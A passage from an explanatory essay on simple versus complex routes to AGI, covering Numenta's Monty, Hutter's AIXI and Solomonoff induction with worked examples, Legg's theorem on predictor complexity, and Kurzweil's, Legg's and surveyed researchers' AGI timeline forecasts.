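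The comparison of computation is less fair. Leadholm and colleagues calculated that Monty needed about 528 million times less computation for training than the one network that matched its accuracy. But that network had first trained on 14 million pictures in more than 21,000 categories, and the calculation counts all of that training even though the test used only 77 objects. Monty's programmers had also built in the geometry of three-dimensional space, which the network had to learn. Monty's advantage therefore comes partly from knowledge that people put in by hand, which fits poorly with the idea of a simple path.

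The work Monty does to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. With 77,000 objects, it would do about a thousand times as much work as with 77. Leadholm and colleagues hope to reduce this by merging maps and reusing maps of common parts.

According to the theory, people use reference frames for everything they know, including mathematics and society, but these tests covered only isolated objects, such as mugs, in a simulator. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), which set out Monty's design, calls the system "a simple, first-generation implementation".

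Numenta had about 20 employees in late 2024 and was promoting technology that improved the performance of existing AI systems. In January 2025 it spun off the Thousand Brains Project as a nonprofit. The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor* reported that the nonprofit had seven full-time employees, with Hawkins as a research adviser and board member. Hawkins had by then kept brain-theory research going for more than twenty years, so a lack of money explains less here than for Novamente.

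The Thousand Brains Project's recent work includes maps of objects made from smaller parts, a robot hackathon and experiments with ultrasound, according to *2025/12* (2025), its talk on the project's history. Hawkins set the project three goals for 2026: expanding its community, building a platform and adding capabilities. In January 2026 it was still posting research talks to its forum, including one on how cortical columns might learn about behavior and causality.

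## AIXI: intelligence in one equation, and a proof that good predictors are complex

Marcus Hutter looked for a single principle of intelligence in mathematics rather than in the brain, where Hawkins looked. Hutter, a German computer scientist with a doctorate in physics, worked at an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland. He published an equation for an ideal agent called AIXI in 2000 and a book about it in 2005. AIXI is the purest example of the simple path because its whole design fits on one line, but no computer can run it. In 2006 his doctoral student Shane Legg, who had earlier worked for both Goertzel and Voss, proved that any very powerful predictor that a computer can run must be complex.

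Hutter thought that AI researchers had never properly defined their problem, and he offered AIXI as a definition. He did not forecast when anyone would build AGI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) acknowledged that many of his colleagues considered intelligence too complicated for a few formulas. He disagreed in theory, because AIXI was simple and seemed to him to do everything they could ask for. In practice he partly agreed, because a real system would probably need many special-purpose methods to save computing time.

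### Weighing every program

Any series of observations fits infinitely many rules, so a predictor needs some way to choose among them. A common approach is to prefer the simplest rule, and program length can again serve as the measure of simplicity. A short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin flips usually can't be much shorter than the full list of results.

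In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed keeping every program that fits the data and trusting the short ones more. A program p that is |p| bits long gets a weight of 2^(−|p|), which is the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string of data x is then

P(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

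and the probability that the next symbol is a is P(xa) / P(x), where xa means x followed by a.

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only three programs fit, with these made-up lengths:

| Program | Length | Relative weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 bits | 64 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 1s | 15 bits | 2 | 1 |
| Repeat 0101011 forever | 16 bits | 1 | 1 |

The chance of a 0 is 64 / 67, or about 96%. If a 1 arrives instead, the first program is ruled out. The second program now has twice the weight of the third, so the chance of another 1 is two in three. The real method does the same with infinitely many programs, whose lengths depend on the programming language.

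Solomonoff's method makes few mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method favors the wrong bit at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence goes on forever. Each mistake at least halves P(x), because the method gave the right bit a chance of at most a half. But P(x) never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the program that generates the sequence is always one of the terms in the sum. Switching to another programming language raises this limit on mistakes by at most a fixed number, because a program can include a translator from one language to the other.

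### From predicting to acting

An agent also has to choose actions, and its actions affect what it sees next. Hutter combined Solomonoff's weights with ordinary planning. At each step, AIXI takes the action

a_k = the first action of the plan p that gives the largest Σ_q 2^(−|q|) · V(p, q)

The symbols mean:

- **k** is the number of the current step, and **a_k** is the action at that step.
- **p** is a plan, which specifies an action for every possible series of observations.
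- **q** is a program for an environment. It takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards.
- **Σ_q** means adding up over every q that would have produced exactly what the agent has observed so far, given what it did.
- **2^(−|q|)** is Solomonoff's weight for an environment program that is |q| bits long.
- **V(p, q)** is the total reward that plan p would collect in environment q between now and some chosen final step.

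Suppose an agent has ten button presses left and only two environment programs fit its history. In the 3-bit program, pressing left earns a reward of 1 and pressing right earns nothing. In the 5-bit program, only pressing right earns the reward. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Pressing left every time scores 10/8 + 0/32 = 1.25. Pressing left once and then sticking with whichever button earns the reward scores 10/8 + 9/32, or about 1.53, while the same plan starting with the right button scores about 1.44. AIXI would therefore press left and learn from the result. The equation needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because a plan that gathers useful information earns more reward later.

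### What "optimal" means here

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter and Legg, explains that no other agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable environments when simpler environments count for more. Another agent can still earn more than AIXI in a particular environment. Hutter illustrated why with two worlds in which the agent's first action sends it to heaven or hell forever. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no agent can do well in both.

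Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that in the class of all computable environments every agent has this property, even one that repeats the same action forever.

They also found that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the programming language used to measure length. They constructed a language that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys some chosen rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. AIXI would then obey the rule, however silly, unless it expected almost no reward from obeying. It could never learn that the penalty wasn't real, because it would have to break the rule to find out. A pure predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next bit whatever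 it guesses.

The language was deliberately chosen to be a bad one, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good method of exploration reduces the problem. The result still weakens AIXI as an argument for the simple path, because the equation fits on one line partly by leaving out the choice of language, and a bad choice can ruin the agent's performance.

AIXI also treats its environment as a program separate from itself. Since no program can compute AIXI, none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI. A robot, by contrast, has a body that its own actions can damage. Hutter recognized in 2003 that a robot starting with no knowledge might run down its battery before learning to recharge, so he thought it would need some built-in abilities to survive. Genewein and colleagues say more recent work has extended the theory to agents that are part of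 their world.

### The cost of a version that runs

No computer can calculate AIXI's sum, because some programs run forever without producing the output needed for a match. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify all such programs. Even after running a program for a year without getting its next bit, a computer cannot always determine whether that bit will ever come.

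Hutter therefore designed a limited version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps of computing for each action. It works like this:

1. Go through every possible mathematical proof up to a certain length, and keep each program that provably never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. Throw out the programs longer than l bits.
3. Run all the others for up to t steps. Each proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
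4. Take the action with the highest claim, observe the result, and return to step 3.

The computing time for each action is proportional to t × 2^l. The proofs take even longer, but they only have to be done once. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to consider. A computer that could run a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

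AIXItl's own code is short, however, because it contains only a fixed procedure and the numbers that set the limits. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any program within those limits whose claims about reward can be proved. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but lack such a proof. Even so, it supports the reply to Goertzel that a short program could find long and clever methods on its own, though AIXItl's search takes an absurd amount of computing.

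Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that use the most recent symbols, and exhaustive planning with random samples of possible futures. The agent learned small games without being told the rules, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. This showed that the theory could lead to a working program, but the approximation gave up most of AIXI's generality, which comes from considering every program.

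Hutter also created a prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text as much as possible. A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, so progress in compression should reflect progress in prediction. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), inspired by the prize, uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor.

### Legg's theorem

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff's method, which is elegant but impossible to run on a computer. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a program that computers can run could be as elegant and nearly as powerful. He allowed the program unlimited time, memory and data.

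A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that reads a finite string of bits and guesses the next one. It "can learn to predict" an infinite sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. K is again the length of the shortest program. Legg wrote P_n for the set of predictors that can learn every sequence whose K is at most n. His theorem states that, for every n,

if p is in P_n, then K(p) > n − c

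where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. In other words, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself have roughly that complexity.

The proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now tied, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. Continuing this way produces 101010…, a simple alternating pattern that the predictor gets wrong at every step.

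The same trick works on any predictor. A program for the contrary sequence can consist of the predictor plus a few instructions that run it, flip its prediction and add the result to the sequence. If these instructions take 50 bits, a predictor of 1,000 bits must fail on some sequence with a program of at most 1,050 bits. If a predictor can learn every sequence that has a program of at most n bits, its contrary sequence has no program that short, so the predictor must be longer than n − 50 bits. A programmer could add a special rule for the contrary sequence, but the new predictor would have a new contrary sequence. Predicting with probabilities does not help, because the program can always add the bit that the predictor rates as less likely.

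*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) traces the basic trick to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Legg's contribution was to work out how complex the predictor and the sequence have to be.

He also showed that his limit is nearly exact, by describing a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and uses one whose output matches the data. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, so the predictor has the number that will continue forever built in. For large n, storing this number takes up nearly all of the predictor's length.

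### Predictors that nobody can prove are good

Legg's second result limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. For any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express the statement "p is in P_n", there is a value of n beyond which nobody can prove the statement from those axioms for any predictor p, although it is true for infinitely many predictors.

Suppose somebody could prove it for n = 1,000,000. Then a short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found such a proof, then print the predictor the proof was about. This search program would contain only the axioms, some fixed code and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. The search program would therefore be a short description of the predictor. But by the first theorem, the predictor's shortest description must be about a million bits long. This is a contradiction, so no such proof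 can exist.

Legg estimated that with reasonable axioms the limit would be around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extended both results to agents that learn from rewards, since these agents have to predict which actions will be rewarded.

This conclusion applies only to one very demanding guarantee. A designer can still prove weaker claims about a program, or explain why it should work on the kind of data it will receive. Despite Legg's result, then, AI designers can still meet Yudkowsky's demand that they explain why their designs should work. But an investor who wanted mathematical proof that a design could learn anything of moderate complexity would never get it, even if the design could.

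### What the theorem means for a simple path

Legg's p is a learning program before it has seen any data. It corresponds to L, which supporters of a simple path believe is short. The theorem limits what any short learning program can do, whatever its data, so they cannot dismiss it by saying that the complexity will come from experience.

The limit is fairly loose, however. The theorem does not rule out a million-bit program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to roughly a million bits. A program of that size takes up 125,000 bytes, or about 2,500 lines of code at 50 characters a line. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but one programmer could write that much code in a few months.

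The theorem also doesn't show that a mind needs many different parts. Legg's nearly optimal predictor is a simple procedure with one enormous number built in. It is complex because that number is long, and it has nothing like the several kinds of learning in Goertzel's Novamente or the interdependent organs in Yudkowsky's theory.

More importantly, general intelligence doesn't require learning every simple sequence. A short program can generate "random" numbers that people cannot learn to predict from the output alone, yet people are generally intelligent. A learning program could have the same weakness and still do all the intellectual work that people do.

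The sequence in Legg's proof is also unusually adversarial, since each bit depends on the predictor's latest guess. Tomorrow's weather does not depend on the forecast. An opponent in a game might do the same with a copy of the program and enough time to run it, so the proof does describe a real weakness. But most of what people want a machine to learn, such as language, physics or how to repair a car, was not designed to defeat it.

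Legg also found that the hard sequences take an extraordinarily long time to compute. He described a short predictor that can learn any sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. A sequence it cannot learn must exceed that limit again and again, and by the hundredth bit the limit is already about 10³⁰ steps. Everyday events seem unlikely to be so hard to compute, and if they are not, a short program can in principle predict them.

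This also explains how Legg's theorem can be consistent with the short code of AIXItl. Both AIXItl and Legg's short predictor exclude very slow programs by considering only those that run within a time limit. Both have short code but need a great deal of computing time. After 100 bits of data, Legg's short predictor tries every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or up to about 10⁶¹ steps in total.

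Legg pointed out that his proof still works if complexity includes computing time, because flipping a predicted bit takes little time. Any fast, short predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is also fast to generate and short to describe. Whether it succeeds in practice depends on how often such sequences occur, which the theorem does not establish.

### Worst cases and average cases

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) compares the worst-case and average error of predictors that come close to Solomonoff's ideal without reaching it, as a trained neural network might. If a predictor falls short by an average of η bits, its extra error can grow to around η × 2^K in an environment whose shortest program has K bits. Averaged over all environments, with simple ones counting for more, the extra error is only around η. For example, ignoring constant factors, a shortfall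 of 0.01 bits could produce an extra error of about 10,000 in a 20-bit environment, but the average would be about 0.01.

Li and Teng think this helps to explain why AI systems can score well on benchmarks and still fail badly on rare tasks. Their result supports the idea that a predictor can be excellent overall despite terrible worst cases. But it assumes that the predictor will meet environments about as often as it did in training, so the average is much less reassuring if the real world differs greatly from the training data.

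A learner with no expectations would fail even on average. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner sees that the rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to guess what it does to 0. Most people would say 0, but 19¹⁶ rules fit the three examples, and equal numbers of them give each possible answer. A learner that treated all these rules as equally likely would do no better than chance.

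Past experience cannot remove the difficulty, because working out what past problems imply about the next one is the same kind of problem. Every learner therefore needs a preference for some patterns over others before it sees any data. The simple path is plausible only if a short statement of that preference is enough. "Prefer short programs" is one candidate, but how short a program is depends on the programming language, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite several philosophers and computer scientists who dispute that the rule is the ideal standard.

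Their own answer is to measure program length relative to what the learner already has, including everything it can look up. A short command can fetch the text of *Hamlet* from the internet, so *Hamlet* is simple for a machine with an internet connection. They prove that no predictor can do much better than Solomonoff's method, applied from this starting point, unless the predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. This fits the idea of a simple path, because a short program with access to a large store of human knowledge can use much longer programs. Solomonoff's method still needs unlimited computing power.

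Hutter himself raised the possibility that a short program would take too long to become intelligent. He wrote in 2003 that evolution had tried out an enormous number of designs and may have stored in human genes the results of calculations that no quick method could repeat. In that case "intelligence could be something complicated", and even a cleverly designed short program might improve too slowly to be useful. Legg's theorem does not rule this out. Hutter called it a more serious problem than the argument that brains rely on physics no computer can simulate.

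### Did neural networks turn out to resemble the ideal?

Later researchers found some evidence that neural networks favor short explanations, as Solomonoff's method does. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several types of network on the output of randomly generated programs. Transformers, the type used in today's language models, predicted this output best, though they did worse on sequences of lengths absent from their training data. This is a fairly direct test because randomly generating programs produces short explanations more often than long ones, as Solomonoff's weights require.

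The networks also did well on inputs they had never seen, which training data cannot fully explain. Ebtekar and colleagues infer that the networks must favor certain patterns from the start. They cite a mathematical result that a large network with random settings disproportionately often behaves in a way that a much smaller network could. They leave open whether this preference extends to short programs in general, which are not the same as small networks.

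*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. Genewein and colleagues are sympathetic to it but accept that AIXI's theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself for an engineer to build a modern combustion engine.

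## Kurzweil, Legg and the polls: forecasts not tied to a project

Goertzel and Voss forecast what their own designs would do, so their dates depended on those designs working. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg instead forecast when someone would build human-level AI, and neither had to know what the design would be.

This can make a forecast much more likely to be right. If twenty teams each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But teams may share an obstacle, such as slow computers or a missing idea, that could make them all fail. Kurzweil and Legg therefore had to argue that the shared obstacles would be gone by a certain date.

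### How Kurzweil reached 2029

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Kurzweil had given that date since 1999, and he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by then. He kept the same date in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

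Kurzweil started by estimating how much computing the brain does. Engineers had already written programs that did the work of a few small parts of the brain, so he scaled up the computing each program needed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the figures for the retina. It detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second, and Moravec judged that a computer needs about 100 instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this part of the retina.

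| Part of the nervous system | Operations a second for that part | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-processing layer of the retina | 10⁹ | 75,000 (weight) | about 10¹⁴ |
| Areas that locate sounds | 10¹¹ | 1,000 (share of neurons) | about 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10⁸ | 10 million (number of neurons) | about 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He took the agreement among the three estimates as a sign that they were about right, but all three could be wrong because they depend on the same assumption, that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram or per neuron as the measured part. None of the measured parts handles planning or language.

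Next he worked out when that much computing would be cheap. A personal computer in 2005 could do a little over 10⁹ operations a second, so it had to improve by a factor of

10¹⁶ / 10⁹ = 10⁷ ≈ 2²³·³

or about 23 doublings. Kurzweil's trend line reached 10¹⁶ in 2025, which implies a doubling every ten months or so. He thought that specialized chips and the idle computers on the internet could bring the date forward, so that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by around 2020. He then allowed about a decade more for the software, which gives a date of about 2030.

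Because the trend is exponential, even a huge error in the first step changes the forecast little. Kurzweil calculated that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the delay would be only about eight years, and a millionfold error would add about fifteen. He also correctly expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ operations a second early in the 2010s, which Japan's K computer did in 2011.

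The price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card of 2025 went on sale at $1,999 and does about 10¹⁴ operations a second at ordinary precision. Per dollar, that is about 1/200 of the speed on his trend line, or a lag of six or seven years at his rate of doubling. The gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use.

A rich laboratory could have bought a computer capable of 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011, but nobody built a human-level machine then or soon afterward. Either the brain does more computation than Kurzweil estimated or the software was the harder problem. His date therefore depends heavily on the decade he allowed for software, the part of his forecast he supported with the least calculation.

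### Would the software arrive on time?

AI Impacts, a research group that collects and examines AI forecasts, reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) why Kurzweil expected the software to be ready in time. He agreed that hardware was not enough and expected the software to come from studying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. In 2005 he counted models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and expected researchers to understand all the regions in detail within two decades. He also cited the small size of the genome as a sign that the task was manageable.

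AI Impacts objects that this shows only that software will develop "fast" in some sense. Kurzweil did not compare its pace with that of hardware or measure it in years. The growth he measured was in data, and understanding can lag far behind data. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons, and decades later they still could not simulate everything the worm does.

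Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, criticized the book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), and Goertzel replied in the same journal a year later. In a summary of the reply, Proulx (2007) lists three of McDermott's criticisms that Goertzel discussed: that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was near, that a successful brain scan would not give people an understanding of intelligence, and that it was unrealistic to say that machines would increase their abilities without limit.

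The criticism about scanning matters most for Kurzweil's 2029 date. His figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second assumes that programmers know what each brain region does and can write a program to do the same job. Copying a brain without understanding it requires simulating the individual connections, which Kurzweil estimated would take 10¹⁹ operations a second. By his own rule, this thousandfold increase means a delay of about eight years. Kurzweil can therefore answer McDermott's objection by accepting a later date, but only if scanners can record a whole brain in enough detail.

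In his reply, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), Goertzel treated copying the brain as an early stage of Kurzweil's plan. Researchers would then study the copies and use what they learned to design an AGI. This is a reasonable answer to McDermott, since an experimenter can stop a simulated brain, change one part and run it again, which nobody can do with a living one. But it adds a research stage of unknown length to a forecast that already had little room for delay.

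Goertzel thought his own approach might reach AGI sooner. He suggested putting talking parrots into the online world *Second Life*, where they would learn language from thousands of users, and later adding humanoid characters that could explore and ask questions. He also agreed with part of McDermott's complaint, that Kurzweil was too confident, and thought Kurzweil should have given ranges with probabilities instead of single dates. Goertzel preferred to lay out several possible futures, including one in which AGI research reaches a dead end, and wrote that AGI might be achievable within the lifetimes of people then alive.

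McDermott's point about limits has little to do with 2029. It applies to Kurzweil's later date of 2045 for the Singularity. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ operations a second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends $10¹² a year on computing, it adds

(10¹² / 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ operations a second

every year, which was Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. He did not consider this enough for a Singularity, and waited until the yearly addition was a billion times larger. AI Impacts could not see why the first of these events would not already transform the world. Kurzweil accepted that physics limits computing, but thought the limits were still very far away. A machine could pass the Turing test in 2029 even if he was wrong about that.

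### Legg's probability curve

Legg gave a range with probabilities, as Goertzel had wanted Kurzweil to do. Legg had finished his doctorate with Hutter and was working with neuroscientists at University College London. Legg (2009) recalled in a December blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He had also predicted that skeptics would deny it when it happened.

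Legg now tried to state his beliefs more systematically. His most likely year for AGI was still about 2025, but his average was 2028 because the probability he gave to the 2030s raised it. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011 and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. For a curve of this kind, the most likely value (the mode), the average (the mean) and the halfway point (the median) are related by

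median = (mode × mean²)^(1/3)

Counting from 2010, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18, so the median is (15 × 18²)^(1/3), or about 16.9 years. Legg's curve gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2026. His forecast would still have been good if AGI arrived in 2030, but a forecast of "2025" alone would have been wrong.

Legg began with supercomputers, as Kurzweil had. He plotted the speed of the fastest machines over 50 years and predicted about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. A machine first reached that speed on the standard test in 2022, only two years later than he predicted. He concluded that hardware was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would still help, because researchers could try more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

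For the algorithms he looked to neuroscience, and in particular to evidence that the brain uses temporal difference learning, a method already familiar in AI. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. After every step, it adjusts the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a hungry animal expects 2 units of reward when it enters a corridor. It gets nothing there, but at the end it smells food and now expects 6. If α, the speed of learning, is 0.1, its estimate for the corridor rises to 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 6 − 2) = 2.4 before it has eaten anything.

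Legg thought findings like this were valuable hints about which designs could work. People had told him for years that learning from reward had nothing to do with AGI, yet the brain, the one working example of general intelligence, seemed to depend on it. Leading experts told him they already had a good idea of how this part of the brain worked and would understand it within ten years. He claimed that as the hints accumulate, the space of possible designs shrinks exponentially.

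That claim is true but less encouraging than it sounds. A hint that rules out half of the remaining designs supplies one bit of information. Twenty hints rule out all but about one design in a million, but if the design takes a million bits to write down, nearly all of that information still has to be found. The hints help most if the design is short or if engineers can fill in the rest by ordinary trial and error.

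Legg was less optimistic about the cortex, which he called the "really tough nut to crack". He doubted that neuroscientists studying it would help AGI designers much for at least five years, because detailed wiring maps would not explain how it worked. He disagreed with Kurzweil on this, and he saw little that was original in Hawkins's book. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would supply a substitute, using networks that build a layered model of the world and predict how it changes. Researchers did develop powerful networks in that decade that model and generate data, though mostly not from the methods he named. This prediction was more useful than his date for AGI because people could check it years earlier.

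In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman, who also wrote about the future of AI, questioned Legg's confidence. He argued that many people with similar knowledge would not give 90% to the same 18 years, and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. As an example, he named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. He also thought cognitive science was too speculative to help, but said he had not read much of it.

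Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Legg had good reasons to think AGI might come soon, but they did not justify giving only about a 10% chance to all dates outside his range combined, including every year after 2036.

### Seventeen years of updates

Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later became its chief AGI scientist, but his forecast hardly changed. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

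He has since applied the forecast to what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He reserves the term full AGI for agents that can also match the best human scientists or composers. The "roughly human level" in his 2009 post may have meant much the same as minimal AGI, but he did not define it precisely enough to be sure.

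In September 2026 he gave the *Financial Times* the same odds, 50% for minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. Responding to OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive, he denied that AGI had arrived. He had once expected such denials to come from skeptics. On November 25 he raised his estimate to 65% for minimal AGI before 2028. If "by 2028" had included 2028 itself, he had also made the deadline a year earlier.

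Forecasts rarely stay within a few years of the same date for as long as Legg's has. Goertzel kept predicting AGI about the same number of years away, so his date moved later as time passed. The time left until Legg's date has shrunk from 18 years to about one, which makes his forecast easier to test.

### What groups of researchers expected

Kurzweil and Legg held unusual views, and a few surveys give some idea of how unusual. A panel at the May 2006 workshop that Goertzel organized discussed what was holding AGI back and how soon it would come. *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?* (2006), a blog post by someone who watched the video, reports that some panelists expected it within a decade and others toward the end of the century.

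The panelists named these bottlenecks:

- too little funding and too few researchers
- clumsy programming languages
- designs whose intelligence is supposed to emerge from the whole, so that nobody can test them step by step
- wildly different approaches and definitions of AI
- the complexity of a system that can generalize widely enough
- work on toy problems that do not convince investors
- ignorance of how to build an intelligent machine, or even of what the goal is
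- no shared vocabulary

More money would clearly help with the first item and might help with several others. But a group that does not know what it is trying to build has little basis for estimating how long the work will take, which may explain why the answers differed by most of a century.

That July, researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer project where AI began as a field. An informal poll asked when computers would "be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% answered "More than 50 years" and another 41% "Never", which leaves 18% for anything sooner.

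This poll is weak evidence of what mainstream experts believed, though people often cite it as their view. AI Impacts does not know how many people answered, and repeats a warning from Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts, that many were probably students. Several dozen graduate students and postdocs did attend with government sponsorship. The question was also very demanding, because "every aspect" could include emotions or consciousness. Somebody could therefore answer "Never" and still expect a machine that does all of a person's intellectual work.

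The veterans of the 1956 project disagreed too. John McCarthy, who had organized it, thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then, while Ray Solomonoff said really smart machines were not far off. Kurzweil told the conference that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many attendees disagreed.

### The survey at AGI-09

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, in March 2009. Eleven were in academia, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups. Seventeen were actively doing AI research.

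The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans. For each, respondents gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that AI would reach it. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers for the Turing test were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

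The respondents were probably more optimistic than other AI researchers, since they had chosen to attend a conference on building AGI. Even so, their median estimate put the halfway date 31 years away. Goertzel's estimate of three to ten years and Voss's of three to six were therefore extreme even among people who shared their goal.

AI Impacts also lists surveys of other groups:

| Survey | Respondents | Median date for human-level AI |
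|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67, in AI and computer science | 2022 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26, in technology | 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Unknown number at the conference | After 2056 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888, online | Between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21, at the conference | 2040 |

The surveys asked different questions, so a gap of a decade or two between them may mean little. Bruce Klein, the president of Goertzel's company, ran the online survey, which probably attracted people who already took the idea seriously. Still, none of the five groups had a median forecast near 2015.

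The AGI-09 respondents disagreed about which milestone AI would reach first, although they expected superhuman AI to come no earlier than the others. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one who thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that poses as a person has to hide its superior abilities. Another said it also has to fake human quirks. A third noted that better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel told people who asked about the Turing test to imagine an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. A prediction about one of these milestones is therefore not necessarily a prediction about AGI.

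The survey also touched on the dispute about simple and complex designs. Most respondents thought a combination of approaches was more likely to succeed than any single technique. Probability theory was the most popular single technique, but none had the support of more than a few people. This favored Goertzel's side of the argument, though he had founded the conference series and was likely to draw people who agreed with him. The respondents also had no successful system of either kind to judge from.

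Their answers about money supported him less. The survey asked how their dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year, and the estimates moved by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some respondents read $1 billion instead. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Several expected so much money to slow the field down by turning researchers into fundraisers and administrators, and some pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, a failed and expensive national program built around one approach. Goertzel and his coauthors thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from more money.

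Goertzel's forecasts depended on funding, so his survey of his peers came close to testing them. Respondents did not think that money would bring AGI within a decade. But Goertzel was asking for a few million dollars a year for one team that had almost nothing, and the first few million may achieve far more than billions added later. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) notes that respondents were most skeptical of massive funding when it went to only a few approaches. Several preferred modest grants to many groups, which could have paid for Goertzel's team along with its rivals.

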